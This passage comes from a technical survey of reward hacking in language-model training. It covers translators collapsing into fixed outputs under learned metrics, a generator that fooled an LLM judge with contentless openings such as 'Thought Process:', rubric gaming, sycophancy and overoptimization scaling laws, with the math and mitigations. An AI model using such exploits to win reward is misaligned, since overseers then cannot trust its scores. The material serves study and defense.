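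BLEURT rose by 15% during this training, while BLEU fell from 28.4 to about zero. The hotel review scored 0.87 when the human translation was "123" and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a".

Yan and colleagues traced the review to the translator's training corpus, which contains many hotel reviews with similar wording, so the translator can easily produce such sentences. They suggest that the same corpus explains BLEURT's high scores, because BLEURT's developers supplemented the human ratings with a large amount of synthetic training data made from translation corpora. Yan and colleagues did not test this by retraining BLEURT without the reviews.

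If they are right, hotel reviews were familiar inputs to BLEURT, but it scores pairs of texts, and competition systems would hardly ever have offered a hotel review as the translation of "123". The review also contains "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that doubles the beginning of the German word for "helpful". Training evidently found a distorted version of a common sentence, and BLEURT scored that version highly.

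The collapse depended on both the language and the metric. BLEURT also failed for English-to-Chinese translation, but when the researchers optimized BLEURT for translation into English, other metrics stayed steady or improved. Optimizing COMET and UniTE, two other metrics trained on human ratings, caused no collapse in any language pair, although BLEU scores fell. BARTScore, which uses no human ratings and scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, did worst. After training on BARTScore, a German-to-English translator translated hundreds of sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated many times. A metric can therefore fail on strange outputs even if it was never trained on human ratings.

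Yan and colleagues found these failures by checking whether the other metrics fell as the optimized one rose. They point out that this check would miss a defect that all the metrics share.

### Translation without a human reference

More recent translation work often has no human translations to compare outputs with, especially for languages with few translated texts. The reward then comes from a quality-estimation model, which reads only the source and the output. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate between many languages and found that such rewards could lead a model to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

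In one example, a model should translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX, a leading quality-estimation model, scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. It gave a Korean translation −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese translation written out twice −2.91. A Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end scored highest of the four, at −2.05.

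A model that compares meanings across languages is vulnerable to outputs that copy the source, because no translation is closer in meaning to the source than the source itself. Covariate shift probably contributes too. Systems in translation competitions seldom answer in the wrong language, so human raters would have had few such outputs to mark down. Liu and colleagues did not examine MetricX's rating data, so this explanation is a guess. In their own training, they added separate checks for the output's language and for whether its words match the source's.

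### A generator that stopped solving problems

Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions a generator that ended up writing almost nothing but "Thought Process:". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, a reference answer and the generator's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

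During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, nearly all the outputs other than "Thought Process:" were similar openings with nothing after them. About half of these were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader marked about 90% of all the outputs as correct.

The same grader did well on ordinary answers. In a sample of 500, its agreement with human judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those answers came from a model that had been asked to show its reasoning and then state a result, so the sample was a weak test of how the grader would judge responses that never reached a result.

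The case fits the definition of covariate shift only loosely, because nobody had trained this grader on a set of rated answers that could be compared with the generator's outputs. Zhao and colleagues suspect instead that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution rather than with the response. An empty response would then pass whenever the grader could solve the problem.

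A partial test of this idea removed the question from the grader's prompt and gave the grader ten responses without any content. On grade-school math, its average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of more general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the mechanism cannot explain every false acceptance.

Zhao and colleagues compare one run that collapsed with one that did not, and they do not estimate how often such training fails. The grader's part in the collapse was probably not bad luck, since in later tests it accepted a bare "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of the questions in each of five test sets. Chance may still have affected whether the generator found this exploit, because it had to write a response that stopped after those words before it could be rewarded for it.

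### Open-ended answers and rubrics

For questions without a single right answer, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it judges the response to meet. If $w_k > 0$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 when the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

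$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished between grader errors, where the grader may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, and rubric gaps, where the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel.

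Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to accept. The table shows the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected. Its last row comes from a separate comparison, in which judges rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medical | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medical | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
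|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality after training | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's own score had leveled off. This growing gap is better evidence of gaming than the increase in the share of new credits that were rejected. When a generator stops making real progress, it earns fewer deserved credits, so the rejected share rises even if the number of false credits stays the same.

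Mahmoud and colleagues do not call this covariate shift, and their analysis of the errors suggests that missing coverage was not the main cause. They sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion, for example by stating one of two required facts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors.

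The generator seems to have produced more of the responses that the grader had misjudged from the start. New types of error should have appeared if it had moved to texts that the grader misjudged in new ways. In the bound, this looks like growth in the weighted error on covered texts, with little contribution from uncovered ones. However, the categories are broad and a language model helped define them, so they could hide some change.

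Better grading did not solve the other problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained generator's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained generator's response on 78.4%. The trained generator's responses scored 1.07 points out of 7 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

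Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' contents explain much of this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might add. The generator trained with these rubrics wrote too much. AgreeSum's reward had the opposite imbalance. It penalized unsupported statements and gave nothing for useful ones, and its generator wrote almost nothing.

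These comparisons depend almost entirely on language models as judges. On single criteria, the panel of judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but no humans rated the overall quality of the responses. The paper also reports only one training run for each combination of grader and subject. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the generator trained with the stronger grader kept improving to the end of training. That seems to contradict the judges' preference for the untrained generator, but HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to things a response should include, so it may reward the same excess.

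*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a generator learns to satisfy the grader without writing better responses. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent.

### Overlap with accidental correlations

Pang and colleagues treat covariate shift as a separate source of error from wrong labels and biased samples. Their Sudoku experiments show that these categories overlap considerably, because in at least two of the three experiments the generator's outputs differed greatly from the rating data.

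| Type of grid | Share of rating data | Share of generator's outputs | Labels for this type in the rating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 7 | 0.05% | about 85% | All wrong |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine numbers | about 0.05% | 84% | Correct, but only about 200 grids |
| Ends in 2–9, when all rated grids end in 1 | 0% | not reported | None |

Grids ending in 7 were about 1,700 times as common in the outputs as in the rating data, and the ratio was nearly the same for invalid grids without repeats. At ratios that high, a reward model with an error rate of 0.1% could be wrong on every output and still satisfy the bound. If the generator had kept writing grids like the rated ones, the reward models' mistakes would have stayed as rare as they were in the held-out tests. All these failures, including those that began with a wrong label or a biased sample, therefore involved some shift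 in the outputs.

The rating data could have taught the reward model more about some of the grids that misled it than about others. The data included about 200 correctly labeled invalid grids without repeats, but 200,000 valid grids also had no repeats, so a classifier could ignore the exceptions and lose almost no accuracy. With enough data of the same kind, a sufficiently flexible classifier would eventually learn to handle them. For grids ending in 2 to 9, a hundred times as much data would not have helped, because every grid in it would still have ended in 1. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to rated texts that resemble the generator's, has the same limit. It can increase the influence of the 200 exceptions, but it can't help with grids ending in 2 to 9 because the data contains none to reweight.

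The boundary is less sharp in real rating data. BLEURT's 58 repetitive translations are too many to count strictly as missing coverage, but probably too few for it to learn much from. The hotel review may combine both problems, if BLEURT learned to favor the wording of common reviews and then scored that wording next to unrelated sentences.

A reward model has to score unfamiliar texts using features it learned from its training data, so an accidental correlation in that data can also determine those scores. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model that learned to favor length might then score a padded 600-word answer even higher, although nobody had rated anything like it.

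Developers can ask people to rate the new kinds of output, but they first have to know what those outputs are. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics fixed in advance do not cover the ways a generator will exploit them, while rubrics updated during training address only behavior that has already appeared. Ratings of the generator's latest texts have the same limitation, because the next update changes the generator.

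## Why training multiplies a small reward error

In the first Sudoku experiment, a final digit found in 0.1% of the reference continuations spread to about 85% of the generator's outputs. This growth can have two causes. The training objective may be highest for a generator that uses this digit in most outputs. Or a different generator may score higher on the objective, but training misses it because the digit pattern is easier to learn. We start with the objective because it has an exact solution.

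### The best generator under a KL penalty

For a single source $x$, the penalized objective $J(\pi)$ is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Because $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the penalty's logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

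The weights in the denominator don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every generator. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

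If one text scores $\delta$ points more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a half-point lead multiplies that ratio by about 148, whether the lead reflects better quality or an error in the reward.

### A pattern in one output per thousand

Suppose a pattern appears in 0.1% of the reference model's outputs. The reward model gives these outputs 1.0 and all others 0.2. Suppose also that 0.2 is what the other outputs deserve, while those with the pattern are worthless. If $p$ is the pattern's original share and $\Delta$ its lead, its share at the optimum is

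$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

| $\beta$ | Share with the pattern | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.9 |

A developer might never notice the pattern at $\beta = 0.25$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the proxy reward has quadrupled and true quality has fallen by three quarters. The pattern's share of outputs passes one half at $\beta = \Delta / \log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is about 0.116 in this example and 0.087 for a pattern ten times rarer. Rarity therefore gives little protection at the optimum, because this threshold depends on $p$ only through a logarithm.

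The last column shows why the reward can so easily outweigh the penalty. Turning a pattern with probability 0.001 into the only output produces a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), however long the texts are. For summaries of 100 tokens, that is less than 0.07 nats per token.

### Which behaviors grow

Real reward models give a range of scores to texts with a pattern and to texts without it. Shapira and colleagues derive the general condition for a behavior to become more common at the optimum. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the behavior, for example 1 if the text agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

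$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(x,y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger $\beta$ in their paper means stronger optimization. The proof starts from the average of $g$ under $\pi^*$, which is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Since $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, subtracting the average of $g$ under that model leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. For a given prompt, the behavior therefore increases exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's outputs.

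For a behavior that is either present or absent, with original share $p$, the change in its share is

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over outputs with and without the behavior. Under weak optimization, when $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and the change is approximately $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the difference in average reward. In that limit, a developer can predict the direction of the change from the reward gap that Shapira and colleagues measured for agreement and correction.

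Stronger optimization can reverse the prediction because the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight. Suppose half of the outputs agree with the user and half correct them. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 2, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. Correcting answers therefore score 0.48 points higher on average. At $\beta = 1$, agreement falls from 50% to 39% of outputs. At $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 81%, nearly all of it from the answers that score 2. A developer who runs a short trial with a large $\beta$ could therefore wrongly predict the result of a longer or less restrained run.

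Shapira and colleagues remark that $p(1-p)$ is near zero when a reference model is confident in its own knowledge, which "effectively eliminates" the growth. That holds only if the behavior is rare enough for the chosen $\beta$. In the worked example, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, but the pattern still reaches 75% at $\beta = 0.1$ because $(m_1 - m_0)/Z$ is about 750.

They also trace the weak-optimization condition back to the raters. When human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the average reward favors agreement if and only if the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one are positive on average. A majority of wins is not enough, because a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against nine tenths of the correcting answers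 and only 1% of the time against the rest, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09.

### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling leaves the generator unchanged and still multiplies a pattern. If a pattern has probability $p$ and always earns the top score, best-of-N returns it whenever at least one of the $N$ samples contains it, which happens with probability

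$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For a pattern in 1% of outputs, this is 47% at $N = 64$ and 92% at $N = 256$.

In the general form given by Shapira and colleagues, the average of $g$ changes by $N\,\text{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U(y)$ is the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$. The covariance is with a power of the score's rank instead of an exponential of the score.

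Best-of-$N$ uses only the ranks of the rewards, so an undeserved advantage of 0.01 points does as much damage as one of 10 points. Under a KL penalty, the smaller advantage would hardly matter. However, best-of-$N$ can make a pattern at most $N$ times as common, whereas the KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ made the pattern in the worked example about 750 times as common.

### Reinforcement learning can only reward what it samples

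The closed-form optimum accounts for every possible text, including texts the generator would never write in practice. But REINFORCE raises the probability of a text only after sampling it. If a generator draws 64 outputs per update, a pattern that occurs in 0.1% of outputs is absent from 94% of updates.

A minimal model shows how much this matters. Give the generator one adjustable score for the pattern and one for everything else, and leave out the KL penalty. Averaged over samples, REINFORCE with learning rate $\eta$ changes the pattern's share at the rate

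$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Rad and colleagues' equation for noisy graders contains the same factor $p^2(1-p)^2$. One $p$ appears because training can reward the pattern only when it is sampled, and the other because a given rise in a rare output's score adds little to its probability. The time until the pattern fills half of the outputs is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. A pattern that starts at 0.01% takes about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.1%, although their thresholds at the optimum differ only slightly.

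Growth in this model also starts slowly and then speeds up sharply. When a pattern rises from 0.1% to 50%, it takes half of the total time to reach 0.2%, and only the last 1.3% of the time to go from 10% to 50%. A developer who checks samples occasionally could see nothing unusual for most of a run and then find the pattern in many of them.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned how far REINFORCE could change a text generator. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a trained translation model. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below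 fourth place, it barely rose in a million updates.

Choshen and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a constant reward of 1 for every token, the score rose to 30.72. A constant reward carries no information, and the updates it causes cancel out on average. But each update raises the probability of the token that the generator happened to draw, which usually makes the most probable tokens even more probable. They call this the peakiness effect and suspect that it accounted for much of the improvement. When they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, the translator learned nothing.

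The constant-reward run shows that a common phrase can become more common during reinforcement learning even if it earns no more reward than its alternatives. Scoring matched outputs with and without the phrase, as OpenAI did for creature words, helps to determine whether the reward is responsible for its spread.

The simulations probably understate how quickly a general exploit can grow, because they model a single token choice in isolation. A real translator shares its parameters across sentences, as Choshen and colleagues note, so the whole dataset reinforces any behavior that earns reward on every sentence. Yan and colleagues' translator, which turned unrelated sentences into the same hotel review, is evidence against the idea that training can only reorder the top few tokens.

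Shared parameters also help explain the Sudoku result, which the closed form does not predict. Valid grids earned nearly the full reward too. If the reference model was as good as the imitation-trained generator, which completed 74.7% of its grids correctly, then at the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ about 0.13% of outputs would end in 7 and almost all the others would be valid. The closed form assumes the generator can set the probability of every text separately, but the actual generator shares a small set of parameters across all prompts. Training therefore probably settled on the final 7 because it was easier to learn than valid completions.

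### How the spread of scores sets the pace

The size of the differences between scores also affects speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the score over the generator's own outputs for a prompt. They prove that the time needed for any fixed gain in expected reward, proxy or true, is at least of the order of

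$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. REINFORCE learns by comparing outputs, so it has little to learn from when all the probable outputs have nearly the same score. In the worked example, the variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, or 0.0006, because only one output in a thousand scores differently from the rest. If the pattern started in 10% of outputs, the variance would be 90 times larger.

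Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of texts correctly can train a generator arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve true quality quickly. The inaccurate model can do this because it scores one good text much higher than all the others, and the order of the remaining texts hardly affects training.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on several rewards, with another reward model standing in for human judgment. One artificial reward ranked all outputs correctly but had compressed differences between scores. It improved true quality much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 65% of the generator's outputs correctly. Across the rewards tested, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance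 and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's outputs. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial reward, since the set was so small, and Razin and colleagues say that the correlation with accuracy can be positive or negative.

Faster learning does not prevent gaming, however. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance in the reward scores speeds up learning from whatever separates them, so if a fault in the reward model separates them, the generator learns that fault sooner.

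### Why test accuracy gives little warning

A held-out test averages over the rating data, whereas training shifts the model toward the texts with the highest scores. Suppose the reward model in the worked example ranks every pair correctly except those in which exactly one text has the pattern, and the test pairs come from the reference model. Such pairs make up $2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.2%, of the total, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. A test set of 1,000 pairs would include about two that it ranks incorrectly. Training on the same reward model at $\beta = 0.1$ would still turn three quarters of the outputs into worthless text.

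A reward model's accuracy counts errors in both directions equally, but scoring bad text too high usually harms training more than scoring good text too low. The generator writes more of any bad kind of text that is overrated, whereas it can usually replace an underrated good kind with other good texts. Egashira and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiments with faulty graders.

The source of the test texts also matters. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs of outputs from the generator, and another only on answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

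| Rating data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the generator's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's outputs only | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| UltraFeedback answers only | 76.2% | 58.7% |

A developer who tested both reward models on UltraFeedback would choose the second, which is accurate on that dataset but not on the generator's texts. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained generators poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

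Held-out performance is still somewhat useful for predicting how a reward model will do under optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reward models of many sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with similar loss on held-out comparisons tended to do about equally well when best-of-1,000 sampling optimized against them, whether a low loss came from more data or from a larger model. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. All their reward models came from one recipe and one source of comparisons, so the held-out loss mostly reflected how well each had learned the same task. None had a planted fault like the Sudoku classifier's.

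### True quality against distance from the reference model

The same paper measured how true quality changes as optimization goes on. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

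They describe distance from the reference model by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. With $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants and the starting quality set to zero, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the paper, where $\beta$ is not the penalty's coefficient) differ between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

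Under weak optimization with a KL penalty, the proxy reward rises by about $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the reward variance, and the KL divergence rises by about $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a reward rise of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, which is proportional to $d$ and explains the square root in its definition. The constant $a$ measures how much of that early rise is a gain in the true reward.

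Random error alone could not bend the curve downward. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each further point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of true reward. Gains shrink, but they never turn into losses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs that have moved away from the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer goes with quality.

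The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which the researchers say is probably wrong. In both cases, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. More rating data also helped, but the constants did not vary with the amount of data in any simple way, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

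Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in quality. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Because the gold model stands in for human raters, these curves don't include errors in the raters' own judgment. If raters favor agreement with a false belief, a proxy can reproduce their choices perfectly, and the gold score would not fall as the generator became more sycophantic. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

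### What later work confirmed and revised

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-N, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the one for reinforcement learning, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

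The missing rule for rating data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model each possible response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}},$$

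where $q$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. (The paper writes $p$ for it.) The $K$ in the bound has the same origin as the square root in Gao and colleagues' curves. The other limit exists because comparisons carry information only about the responses in them, and the best of $n$ normally distributed values rises only with $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify about 4.6 nats more. Robustness therefore improves slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

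In one set of experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels for proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward achievable with each proxy grew slowly with the data size $M$. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation between data sizes, and still about 95 to 96% when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fit about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

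This law describes the best attainable result but not the decline beyond it, so it supplements Gao and colleagues' curves. It is also based on selecting and reweighting existing outputs. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and training a generator to future work, and the Sudoku result shows that training can end up far from the reweighted optimum.

### Whether more capable generators exploit errors more

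In their survey, Wang and colleagues assume that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. They hypothesize that this happens because a single score compresses many human aims, so some bad texts score as well as good ones, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding the bad ones.

The most direct support comes from tasks outside language. Pang and colleagues summarize experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who gave agents deliberately flawed rewards in traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose monitoring and a video game. More capable agents, meaning those that were larger or had trained longer, exploited the flaws better and ended up with a lower true reward. Counting longer training as capability makes it somewhat harder to separate the effect of capability from that of further optimization, since Gao and colleagues found that true reward falls with further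 optimization even when the generator's size is fixed.

In text, Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started out better and gained less, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected the larger generator to overoptimize sooner, and a comparison of only two sizes cannot rule out such a trend. For simple features, the 2024 study of direct alignment methods suggests the opposite trend, since smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length.

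The closed form suggests why the results might differ. A capable generator's ordinary outputs may already score well, so a false pattern has a smaller advantage over them. If everything else in the worked example earned 0.8 instead of 0.2, the pattern would reach 0.7% of outputs at $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 75%. A capable generator can also write text that a weaker one cannot, including wrong answers persuasive enough to earn a top score, which raises both the number of exploits and their starting frequency. As generators improve, crude exploits such as padding or a stock opening should therefore offer less advantage, while subtle ones should become easier to reach.

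Gao and colleagues' experiments could show only crude reward gaming. They judged their GPT-3 models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

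## Fixes that limit how far the generator can move

A developer can try to keep the generator away from a reward model's mistakes without knowing where they are. These methods restrict the generator and leave the reward unchanged. They assume that the worst errors occur on texts that people, or the generator before reinforcement learning, would rarely write. Errors on ordinary texts remain, and the developer hopes they do little harm.

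### What each method computes

The oldest approach mixes reinforcement learning with imitation. Developers either alternate the two kinds of update, as Lewis and colleagues did for their bargaining agents, or add the two objectives together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

The second term keeps human texts probable, but it only slightly penalizes the generator for adding a new pattern. If the new pattern makes up half of the outputs and the other texts keep their relative probabilities, each human text becomes half as probable. The average log-probability of human texts then falls by only 0.7 nats, however strange the new pattern is.

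The KL penalty depends on how much more probable a text has become. Raising a pattern's frequency to half of all outputs adds 2.8 nats to the KL divergence if the pattern began in one output in a thousand, and 6.2 nats if it began in one in a million.

Early stopping adds no extra term; the developer ends training at a chosen step or distance from the reference model. This can work well against rare exploits because, in the simple model of REINFORCE described earlier, the time a pattern takes to become dominant is inversely proportional to its starting share.

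A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell the generator's outputs from human texts. Pang and colleagues suggest alternating its updates with the generator's and pushing the generator toward outputs that it cannot distinguish. If $D(x,y)$ is the estimated probability that a text is human, one way to do this is to add $\beta \log \frac{D}{1-D}$ to the reward. For an ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of both kinds, this equals

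$$\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

so on average it is a KL penalty measured from human writing instead of from the reference model. Real discriminators fall well short of this ideal, and adversarial training of text generators is difficult. Pang and colleagues expect one to remove only bad outputs that are easy to identify. Near-empty summaries would be a natural target.

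Developers can also train the generator only on existing demonstrations, without sampling new text from it, as Pang and He He did in earlier work. In a simple version, training maximizes the sum of the demonstrations' log-probabilities, each weighted by its reward. The best generator then produces each text in proportion to its frequency among the demonstrations times its reward. A pattern that has five times the usual reward becomes at most five times as common, and one that never occurs in the demonstrations gets no direct reinforcement.

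Training on fixed texts does not always give this protection. DPO also uses a fixed set of comparisons, but its loss depends only on how the probability ratio of the preferred text compares with that of the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

Halving the probabilities of both texts in a compared pair leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to texts nobody compared. This may contribute to the eventual decline in quality under direct alignment algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance from the starting model and win rate but did not stop the decline.

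### Which errors they can reach

The success of all these methods depends more on whether the overrated texts are rare in the material that anchors the generator than on why they were overrated. Few human continuations of a Sudoku grid end in 7, so an anchor can discourage that pattern even though it came from annotation errors. It can also discourage ellipses, which spread through an accidental correlation. It helps less with the Sudoku shortcut that rewarded a bottom row without repeats, because every human grid has such a row. A discriminator would have to learn the rest of the rules to detect that the generator's grids were invalid.

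Restricting the generator helps with covariate shift only if the texts near the anchor resemble the rated ones. In the Sudoku experiment, every rated grid ended in 1, so a generator that perfectly imitated ordinary grids would still have produced grids outside the rating data.

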